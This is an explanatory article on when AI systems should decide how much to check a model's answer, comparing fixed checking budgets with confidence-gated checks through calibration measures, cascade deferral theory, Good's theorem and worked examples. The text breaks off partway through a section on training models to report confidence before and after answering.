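# Should AI models decide how much to check an answer before or after seeing it?

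## What does it mean to set checking effort before or after an answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes write things that are wrong. *Verification effort* is the computation, tool use or human time used to find out whether an answer is right. There is rarely enough of it to check everything closely, so any system built on a model follows some rule, written down or not, for how much effort each answer gets. The rule can set the amount before the answer exists, or set it afterward based on how sure the model seems to be.

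Take a small question: how many zeros stand at the end of 125 factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 125? Each zero needs one factor of 2 and one factor of 5, and since 2s are plentiful it is enough to count the 5s. There are 25 multiples of 5 up to 125. Five of them are multiples of 25 and contribute a second 5, and 125 itself contributes a third. That makes 31. Suppose a model overlooks the last 5, answers 30, and attaches a confidence of 0.95. (The best current models would seldom slip on something this easy, but the case is short enough to follow.)

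Under a *committed budget*, the designer decides in advance that every answer, including the correct ones, gets a fixed amount of checking, such as one check by a short program. In this case the program computes the factorial, counts 31 zeros, and exposes the error.

A *confidence gate* checks an answer only if the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 goes straight to the user and the checking program never runs. If that answer is wrong, it is a *confident error*, which is a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. If the model had given the same answer a confidence of 0.6, the program would have run and found the mistake.

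The budget can also come from a prediction, with a separate rule that sets the amount of checking from the question alone. The rule might require the program run because past results show that models make mistakes on counting problems, or require no checking because the short wording makes the question look easy. The 0.95 doesn't affect the amount, which is set before there is an answer. This budget is still committed, even though it varies from question to question. If the model gets this question right nine times in ten, nothing in the question shows whether today's attempt is the wrong one.

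Which policy is the better bargain depends on what checks cost and what errors cost, and the next section derives the rule.

### What counts as a check

The check that takes the least effort is for the model to reread its own solution. This may well fail in the factorial case, because every line in the solution is true but one is missing. Solving the problem again by a different method is a stronger check. Google's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, shows a sample in which Gemini solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 by factoring, gets −2, and then goes through the quadratic formula, completing the square and substitution. The first two of these would expose most mistakes in the factoring. Substitution is weaker, since it would also pass an answer that gave only one root of an equation with two.

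A system can also ask the model the question again and compare the answers, run a test (the program that counts zeros), or call a *verifier*, meaning a model, program or person that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. The value of each check depends on its *catch rate*, the share of the wrong answers it examines that it identifies as wrong. A checker can also err by rejecting right answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims and Claude Sonnet 5 compare each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers reviewed those 20 by hand and overturned 15. They reviewed only the claims Sonnet had marked as contradicted, so this process had the same weakness as a gate, and any false claim that Sonnet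 had passed as supported would have stayed in the data as true.

### Confidence before and after the answer

"How sure is the model?" has two meanings. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two conditional probabilities, where the bar reads "given":

- pre-answer confidence = P(correct | question)
- post-answer confidence = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Pre-answer confidence is the model's estimate of how often it would get a question right. If it would answer the factorial question correctly in nine attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 0.9, whatever happens on any one attempt. Post-answer confidence is about a specific attempt, here the one that ended in 30. The question and the answer together determine that 30 is wrong, but the probability reflects only what the model can detect. It is the share of correct answers among all those the model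 would rate as highly as this one.

If both estimates are sound, seeing the answer spreads the individual confidence values apart without changing their average. Suppose post-answer confidence is 0.98 on each of the nine right attempts and 0.18 on the wrong one. The average is (9 × 0.98 + 0.18) / 10 = 0.9, which is the pre-answer figure. A gate depends on the spread between those values. A later section covers whether real models achieve it and how researchers train them to give both figures.

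### Four ways to measure confidence

*Token probabilities* take almost no extra computation to get. A model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives a single number. But Finlay and colleagues note that these probabilities are predictions about tokens, not about whether the answer is correct. A model that has just reasoned its way to 30 will put nearly all its probability on writing "30", whether or not its reasoning was sound.

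*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes out on request, either along with the answer or in a second call about a fixed answer (researchers call the second version P(True)). It needs only the ordinary text interface, so it is available even for commercial models whose internals are closed. However, it is sensitive to wording. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as the probability of being right and once as the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. Depending on the model and the phrasing, the confidence crossed 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers. A gate at 0.8 would have checked those answers under one phrasing but not another.

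*Agreement among samples* means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples, so their score is coarse and can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same misconception in every sample. DeepSeek Flash got nine of the 99 questions wrong, and on four of those nine, all three new samples matched the wrong answer. The same happened on two of Sonnet's eight errors. These counts are small, but they show that unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

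A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether the answer will be right from the numbers inside the network as the model works, rather than from the text. Probes are attractive because, as Finlay and colleagues report from earlier research, models may encode information about their own correctness that their responses don't reliably show. A probe needs access to the network's internals and answers already marked right or wrong.

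### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers grade these measures on two properties, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers: of the answers given at 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share correct and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

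ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

*AUROC* measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Three imaginary models each answer ten questions, getting eight right and two wrong. The gate checks anything below 0.9.

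| Model | Confidence on the 8 right answers | Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 on all | 0.8 on both | 0 | 0.5 | all ten answers |
| B | 0.98 on all | 0.85 on both | 0.186 | 1 | the two wrong answers |
| C | 0.9 on seven, 0.4 on one | 0.9 on one, 0.4 on one | 0.04 | 0.69 | one right and one wrong |

Model A always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless as a gate. Any threshold checks either every answer, as at 0.9, or none, as at 0.75. Model B is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a gate on its confidence works perfectly once someone has found the right threshold. Model C is closer to models in practice. Its AUROC compares confidence across the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in seven pairs, equal confidence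 in eight and lower confidence in one. Ties count as half, which gives (7 + 4) / 16. One of Model C's two errors gets past the gate.

Model A has a real counterpart. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model by several methods and tested it on mathematics problems with numerical answers. One method, CoCA-lite, reached an ECE of 0.023, close to the 0.022 of their own method, CALIBER, but its AUROC was 0.508, against 0.797 for CALIBER. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.143. The CoCA-lite model answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.828 would have earned almost the same score, 0.828 × 0.172, or about 0.142.

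On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, confidence stated along with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement among samples had lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, respectively. These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors.

A gate can miss important errors even when the AUROC is high, because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while the gate's success depends on the few errors with high confidence. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong. Nine of those have the lowest confidence of all 100 answers, and the tenth has the highest. The AUROC is 0.9, which looks excellent, but any gate that leaves even one answer unchecked will miss the tenth error.

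### Three choices that are easy to run together

When the checking effort is set is independent of whether the checker sees the answer. A budget committed before the answer can be used for a second model that reads each solution, or for solving each question twice from scratch and comparing the results. A confidence gate, which sets the effort after the answer, can trigger either kind of check.

Meyer and colleagues used several of these arrangements side by side. In the P(True) call, the model judged an answer it was shown, while in the agreement test the same model answered again without seeing that answer. When Sonnet judged the biographical claims, it saw each claim but not the confidence DeepSeek had attached to it, so this arrangement falls between the other two.

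The remaining choice is who checks and with what tools, which largely determines whether the check can find the error. In the factorial example, the model might give its answer of 30 a confidence of 0.6, and the gate would correctly trigger a check. But if the same model only rereads its work, it may not notice the missing 5. An experiment comparing "always run the program" with "reread when unsure" would probably favour the program, but it would show almost nothing about timing. A fair comparison of when to decide on checking has to use the same checker in both conditions.

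### What users set and what models adjust

Commercial models in late 2026 combine the policies. The user picks an effort level with the request, before the model answers, and the model decides how to use effort within that level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its levels, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and *GPT-6 Astra* describe OpenAI's, and Google's *思考型*, a Chinese-language page on thinking models, describes those for the Gemini 4 family.

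| Developer | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh and max on the newest models | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| OpenAI | none to max, depending on the model; low to max on GPT-6 Astra | varies; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | low to xhigh on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen; low to high on Gemini 4 Argon | high on Neon and Hydrogen; medium on Argon |

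These levels are looser than a committed budget. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The strict limit is a separate cap on the total number of tokens, covering both reasoning and reply. On OpenAI's models, a request can hit the cap while the model is still reasoning, and the user then pays for the reasoning but gets no visible answer.

Below the cap, the model adjusts how much it reasons. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude judges the complexity of each request and decides whether to reason at length and how much, which resembles predicting a budget from the question. It can reason again between tool calls, after seeing what a search or test returned, so it makes part of the decision with some evidence available. No effort level guarantees that it will reason at length on a given request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement,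 in which reasoning adapts to the request by default and a level steers it. OpenAI's models likewise use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any given level.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has no separate setting for checking. According to Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort setting controls how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads and how much it verifies. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check in long agent prompts. A user who lowers effort to save money on finding answers may therefore also reduce checking without intending to.

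None of these settings is a confidence threshold. A developer who wants one has to run the question at low effort, collect a confidence figure, and send the doubtful cases back at higher effort. On their newer models, Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers change the effort level partway through a conversation while keeping the earlier text cached, which makes the second pass cheaper.

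## When is it right to check only the answers a model doubts?

Engineers faced this question long before language models existed. A machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten addresses can guess at every unclear address or pass the worst ones to a clerk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for such a system and the trade-off between rejecting more inputs and making more errors on the rest. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule in terms of penalties that the designer sets for wrong answers and rejections. The system rejects an input when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 0.9.

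Researchers now call this *selective prediction*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks, using two measures. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Each confidence threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve.

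Geifman and El-Yaniv thought that the consequences of a model's decisions, such as an autopilot handing back the wheel, are often too hard to quantify, so they let the user set a target error rate instead. Their algorithm sorts labelled examples by the model's confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical bound on the true error rate under the target. They tested it on a network that sorted small pictures into ten categories with 93.54% accuracy. With a target of 1% error, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the network answered 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong, or about 36 of some 3,900. The method limits the number of these confident errors but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

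The same framework applies to language models that decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at matched coverage, because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions.

Unlike a reject option, which drops a doubted answer for a fixed penalty, a confidence gate passes the answer to a checker, which may miss the error.

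### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the post-answer confidence, and suppose for now that it is well calibrated. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user, k the cost of a check, and r the catch rate on answers of this kind. If someone corrects every error the check finds, the check saves (1 − p) × r × L on average. It is worth running when

(1 − p) × r × L > k, which is the same as p < 1 − k / (r × L).

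Suppose an error costs $1 and a check costs 5 cents. If the check catches 80% of errors, the threshold is about 0.94. If it catches only 20%, the threshold drops to 0.75, because a weak check is worth its cost only on answers that are more likely to be wrong. With a perfect check, the threshold is 0.95 and the rule is the same as Chow's, with the cost of the check as the cost of rejection. A gate's threshold therefore depends on the checker and the cost of an error as well as on the model.

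*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version of the rule for choosing among several levels of checking. The setting is a chain of steps in which each step may inherit an error from the one before. Moving up one level pays when

added cost ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × (added catch rate),

where λ is the cost of an error, μ is the chance that the input is already corrupt, and g is the chance that the step itself goes wrong. The check finds only inherited errors, so when most errors are new ones, even a perfect check has limited value.

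In a long chain, however, better checking also leaves fewer errors in the inputs to later steps, so μ falls. The paper gives the long-run error rate as g / (g + r − g × r), with r the catch rate. If g is 5%, raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% cuts the error rate from 9.5% to 6.2%. The one-step rule, which holds μ at 9.5%, would predict a drop to only 6.8%.

Checks can also introduce errors. If a check turns a share f of right answers into wrong ones, the expected gain in accuracy is (1 − p) × r − p × f. With a confidence p of 0.95, a catch rate r of 80%, and f at 5%, the gain is 0.04 − 0.0475 = −0.0075, so the check would not be worth running even if it took no time or compute.

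### The best rule for calling a second model

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the general form of the rule for a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and a deferral rule decides whether to call a more expensive one. Write η₁(x) for the probability that the cheap model is right on input x, η₂(x) for the probability that the expensive model is right, and c for the price of the call, measured in errors. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the rule with the lowest total of errors and call costs. It defers exactly when

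η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

A check fits the same formula. If η₂ is the chance that the answer is right once the checker has finished with it, then η₂ − η₁ is the expected gain above, (1 − p) × r − p × f, and c is k / L. (The classifiers in the paper always give the same answer to the same input. For a language model that samples its answers, both probabilities should take the particular answer into account.)

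A confidence gate uses only η₁, the probability that the first model's answer is wrong. By Lemma 4.1 of the paper, this is good enough when ranking inputs by η₁ gives the same order as ranking them by η₁ − η₂, the second model's advantage. The answers most likely to be wrong must also be the ones on which that advantage is largest. This condition holds when the second model is equally reliable on every input, such as when it is never wrong.

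Suppose both models have a 50% chance of being right on one question, while on another the cheap model has a 70% chance and the expensive one 95%. The gate defers the 50% question first, which gains nothing, although deferring the other would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points.

Jitkrittum and colleagues built three settings where checking only the answers a model doubts goes wrong. In one, a small network could recognise every category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while a bigger second network specialised in dogs, having trained on every dog picture but only a small fraction of the rest. The gate kept sending the bigger network doubtful pictures of other things, which it classified poorly. When the bigger network had trained on all the pictures, using its confidence as well as the small network's to decide what to send added little.

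In another setting, the researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Both models were near chance on those categories, and the small model's confidence was low, so the gate called the larger model on pictures where it could do no better. In the remaining setting, the data shifted between training and use. Some categories had 500 training pictures and others only 50, but the test weighted them all equally. The larger model did better on the rare categories, and the small model's confidence didn't reflect this.

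In all three settings, a learned rule did better than the gate. The researchers trained a very small network to predict, from the first model's output probabilities, how much the second model would gain. But learned rules aren't always dependable. When the researchers let the dog specialist train on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training data well but failed on new pictures.

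### Doubtful answers are not always fixable ones

With language models too, a signal that predicts whether an answer is wrong can be worse at predicting whether a second look would help. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) paired a Gemma model of 1 billion parameters with one of 12 billion on 250 school mathematics problems. It used disagreement among ten samples from the small model as the sign of doubt. This disagreement predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted which of those errors the large model would correct with an AUROC of only 0.734.

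The small model got 62.8% of the problems wrong, and both models failed on 42.8%, so calling the large model could help on 20%. Pishehvar and colleagues argue that these problems are in the middle of the difficulty range, since both models solve the easy problems and neither solves the hardest.

The gate still did well. Sending the most doubtful 56% of problems to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, against 43.5% for sending the same number at random. It also beat using the large model for every problem, which gave 48.4%, because the large model sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. This happened on 4.3% of the problems sent when the share sent was 56%, and on 8.5% when it was 89%. Accuracy at the higher share was 49.6%.

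Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, has an exact formula for what a gate adds. For two models, the gain in accuracy over deferring at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

v₁ × (A₁ − ½) − v₂ × (A₂ − ½).

A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence as a predictor of its own correctness, and A₂ is the AUROC of that confidence as a predictor of the *second* model's correctness. Each v is the share of answers the corresponding model gets right times the share it gets wrong. If confidence mostly tracks how hard a question is for models in general, both terms are large and cancel.

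Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores in cascades of up to three models, keeping A₁ at 0.9. On a set of mathematics problems, scores that reflected only the first model's own correctness beat random deferral by 3.9 percentage points. As Bouchard mixed in more shared difficulty, the gain fell to 1.7 points and then became a loss of 1.1 points. A gate with an AUROC of 0.9 can therefore do worse than random deferral. Results were better with real confidence scores, where two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points across five benchmarks.

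A similar problem occurs when one model judges another's answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the margin between a judge's scores was almost uncorrelated with the gain from consulting a more reliable source. Asking the judge for a range around each score, or sampling its scores repeatedly, raised the correlation to about 0.26.

Sometimes the second model is worse than the first. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model passed the decisions it was least confident about to a slower reasoning model. For one fast model trained on the task, this beat passing on decisions at random but never beat letting the fast model make every decision. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a specialised model scored 94.1% alone and 92.9% after passing a tenth of its answers to a larger general model. In a related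 test with the released version of the specialised model, a learned rule for choosing which answers to pass on did no better than ranking them by the model's top probability.

All these gates also depend on a given confidence level meaning the same thing for every answer. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for four groups of answers, sorted by the resources a check would need. The figures are the share of checked answers that were wrong when the budget was 10% of the resources needed to check every answer.

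| Model and task | Random checks | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, programming | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 51.3% | 51.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.2% | 52.4% | 32.2% |

The single threshold did no better than chance on GPT-4o-mini's programs, but it did far better than separate thresholds on Qwen3's mathematics. Separate thresholds therefore don't always help, and Yang recommends testing on a trial batch which arrangement works. In older work on pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

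### Can it hurt to look at the answer first?

The best rule for setting checks after seeing the answer can't be worse than the best rule for setting them in advance, because a designer can always choose not to use the answer. This is an argument against setting the checks in advance, which a designer might otherwise prefer because confidence can mislead in so many ways.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general form of this in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all reached similar results earlier. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a compact version of the proof. Let EU(a | e) be the expected value of action a after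 observing e. Someone who acts without looking gets the best single action for the average case:

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each observation:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

For every e, the action chosen after seeing e is at least as good as the one chosen without seeing it, so the sum over e is at least as large.

The model in the earlier example is right nine times in ten and, after answering, has a confidence of 0.98 in nine cases and 0.18 in the tenth. Suppose an error costs 100 cents, a check costs 6 cents, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the designer has to decide from the question alone, skipping the check costs an average of 10 cents per question and running it costs 8, so the best committed policy is to check everything. A rule that uses the confidence skips the answers at 0.98, at an expected cost of 2 cents each, and checks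 the one at 0.18, at an expected cost of 22.4 cents. The average is about 4 cents per question, half the cost of the committed policy. By Good's theorem, seeing the confidence helps only if it might change the decision to check. If a check cost only 1 cent, both rules would check everything, so seeing the confidence would gain nothing.

The proof holds only if the information is free, and confidence estimated by repeated sampling is not. When Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten samples per question, their best-performing gate cost 39% more than calling the large model every time, with model size used as a proxy for price. With five samples, some settings of the gate were cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate. Wheeler holds that all apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a similar hidden cost of learning.

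Looking at the answer must also leave everything else unchanged. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader can find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out takes no effort, but it spoils the novel. Seeing an answer may similarly make a checker less reliable if the checker finds it persuasive, as a later section discusses. That would be a reason against showing the checker the answer, but not against using the model's confidence in the answer to decide whether to run the checker.

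Finally, the decision-maker has to use the information correctly. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. A person who bets on odd or even after glancing will therefore favour the wrong side every time. On their account, the person can't correct for this because the glance doesn't reveal exactly which three positions it has left open. Other philosophers dispute that account, but the example shows how evidence can systematically mislead even someone who reasons properly from it.

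For models, the more common danger is that someone trusts confidence scores that are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Suppose that in the 6-cent example the model still gives nine answers in ten a confidence of 0.98, but every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The gate skips those nine, and the average cost is 9.8 cents per question, while checking everything still costs 8 cents.

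Good's theorem is also about the best rule that uses *all* the evidence. A gate with one threshold is not that rule, because it reduces the question and the answer to a single number. A committed budget that gives more checks to, say, long programs could beat such a gate without contradicting the theorem. Under the same assumptions, the best rule that uses both the type of question and the model's confidence would do at least as well as either.

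### A thousand answers and 300 checks

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, and the budget covers 300 equally priced checks. The model is confident in 700 answers and doubts the other 300, of which 100 are wrong. The gate checks all 300 doubted answers. The alternative is to check 300 of the 1,000 answers at random.

| Case | Confident answers that are wrong | Catch rate, doubted answers | Catch rate, confident answers | Errors the gate finds | Errors random checks find |
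|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% (35) | 80% | 80% | 80 | about 32 |
| 2 | 20% (140) | 80% | 80% | 80 | about 58 |
| 3 | 20% (140) | 20% | 80% | 20 | about 40 |

Case 1 has 135 errors. Random checks reach 30% of them and catch 80% of those, or 32.4 errors on average. The gate, which checks only the answers the model doubts, is the obvious choice here, even though it never examines the 35 errors the model is confident about.

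In case 2, most of the errors are in confident answers, and the gate misses all 140 of them. It still finds more errors than random checking does, because a doubted answer has a one in three chance of being wrong and a confident one only a one in five chance. Each check on a doubted answer finds 0.27 errors on average, against 0.16 for a check on a confident answer. If checks on both groups cost the same and catch the same share of errors, checking confident answers would be better only if more than a third of them were wrong. A badly calibrated model could be wrong that often when it is confident.

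Case 3 changes only the catch rate on doubted answers, which reverses the result. A check on a doubted answer now finds 0.07 errors on average, so random checking finds twice as many errors as the gate, and spending all 300 checks on confident answers would find 48. This could happen if the model's doubts were mostly about obscure facts that the checker also lacks, while its confident errors were slips that a short program can expose, like the missing factor of 5 in the factorial problem. With the other figures as in case 2, the gate finds fewer errors than checking confident answers when the catch rate on doubted answers is below 48%.

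The cost of checking can have the same effect. If the doubted answers in case 2 were long proofs that cost twice as much to check, spending the same amount on each group would find 0.13 errors among the doubted answers for every 0.16 among the confident ones. Bouchard applies the same comparison to the next unit of money spent. In a well-tuned cascade, the ratio of expected gain to expected cost must be equal at every threshold. As long as checking one group of answers finds more errors per unit of cost than checking another, moving money toward that group finds more errors in total.

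A confidence gate checks only the answers a model doubts, so it always misses confident errors, and a single miss doesn't show that the gate is a bad idea. It is the wrong choice only when checking confident answers would have found more errors for the same effort than the checks it made. How often models are confidently wrong has to be measured, and a gate's own records can't show this unless someone also checks a few confident answers.

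## Does a model judge its chances better before or after it answers?

A committed budget that varies by question depends on the model's confidence before it answers, while a confidence gate depends on its confidence afterward. After answering, the model can use both the question and its answer, so its later estimate should be at least as good as its earlier one. In experiments it usually is, but the gain is often small, and in a few cases the earlier estimate did better.

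### P(IK) and P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied estimates made before and after answering, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. To get P(True), the estimate made after answering, they showed the model a question with an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it gave to A.

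P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's confidence before it answers. The researchers added a small extra output to the network and trained that output on the model's own record of right and wrong answers. The model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

After the largest model was trained on trivia, its P(IK) estimates separated the trivia questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for story completion. Calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because the estimates were too low.

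P(IK) may depend more on how hard a question is for models in general than on what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points. As Bouchard's formula showed, confidence that mostly reflects shared difficulty is a poor guide to when a second model will help.

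The AUROC of 0.864 can't be compared with a figure for P(True), because it measures how well questions are sorted, while P(True) sorts individual answers. A fair comparison needs both estimates for the same attempt, each scored against whether that attempt was right.

### Asking the same model twice

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on seven models. Each model first estimated its chance of success under an instruction not to solve the problem. It then answered, and finally estimated the probability that its answer was correct. (Kale borrowed the names for the two estimates from psychology, and a later section covers the studies of people.)

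The questions came from nine datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA for factual recall, GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH for mathematics, and RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA for logic. Kale chose samples in which neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. The last three rows of the table show averages for five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

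| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
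| Five open models | factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models | mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Five open models | logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

AUROC was higher when models judged their chances after answering in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and domain, usually by 0.08 or less. In mathematics, the average for the two closed models rose from 0.61 to 0.77, but nearly all of that gain came from Claude, which rose from chance level to 0.79. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03.

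The exception is Claude on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) suggests that writing out long reasoning can create false certainty. However, the 95% intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

The two papers also report different results for Claude's calibration on logic. In the table above, its ECE improves from 0.34 to 0.27, but in *Beyond Calibration* it worsens from 0.341 to 0.472. The papers describe different sets of questions, yet 22 of their 24 ECE and AUROC figures for the closed models are the same after rounding. The closed-model figures are best treated as one set of measurements, and it is unclear which questions they come from.

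Kale had every model choose its most likely next token, so the question alone determined the answer. A perfect predictor could have known in advance whether the answer would be right. The answer therefore held no new information in the strict sense, and anything a model gained by answering came from working it out. *Beyond Calibration* limited answers to 450 tokens, and the results may differ for models that reason at much greater length.

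Post-answer confidence cost 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as pre-answer confidence, because the model had to write an answer first. That difference matters when choosing which model to use or whether to search for sources. But Kale points out that a system that needs the answer anyway has to make only one more short request. A confidence gate is such a system, so the lower cost of pre-answer confidence is little reason to base a gate on it.

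### Predicting the later estimate in advance

On the open models, Kale also trained probes, which estimate confidence from inside the network. The best probes beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC, both before and after the answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a larger difference, with a correlation with accuracy of 0.04 for stated confidence before fine-tuning and 0.73 for a probe's confidence after fine-tuning. Because both the training and the way of measuring confidence changed, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

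Kale then tried to get some of the benefit of answering without the answer, through a method called *future confidence distillation*:

1. Train a probe on the network's state after the answer to predict whether the answer is right. This probe is the teacher.
2. Record the teacher's estimate, tᵢ, for each training question.
3. Train a second predictor on the network's state before the answer, so that its estimate ĉᵢ comes as close as possible to the teacher's. It minimises Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)².

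Only the second predictor runs in use, and it needs only the question. Training it on the teacher's scores likely helps because "right" and "wrong" are crude labels. A lucky guess and a sound solution both count as right, but the teacher may give the guess 0.55 and the sound solution 0.95.

| Domain | AUROC before, trained on right and wrong | AUROC before, distilled | AUROC after, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
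| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, distillation closes between 53% and 72% of the gap. Kale gives recovery rates of 66%, 59% and 32% for the three domains, which don't follow from the averages. Distilled predictors trained on only 25 examples were better calibrated than probes trained directly on 25 right-or-wrong labels, although the teacher had learned from the full training set. The predictors also worked on new datasets within the same domain, but gave no consistent benefit in other domains. A designer could use one to set a budget for a familiar kind of question, but couldn't assume that a predictor trained on trivia would work for mathematics.

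### Training a model to give both figures

Finlay and colleagues trained models to state confidence twice in the same response, before reasoning and after answering. Their method, CALIBER, has the model attempt each training question 32 times. Write cᵢ = 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N attempts, the two targets are:

- before the answer: p̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N, the share of all attempts that were right
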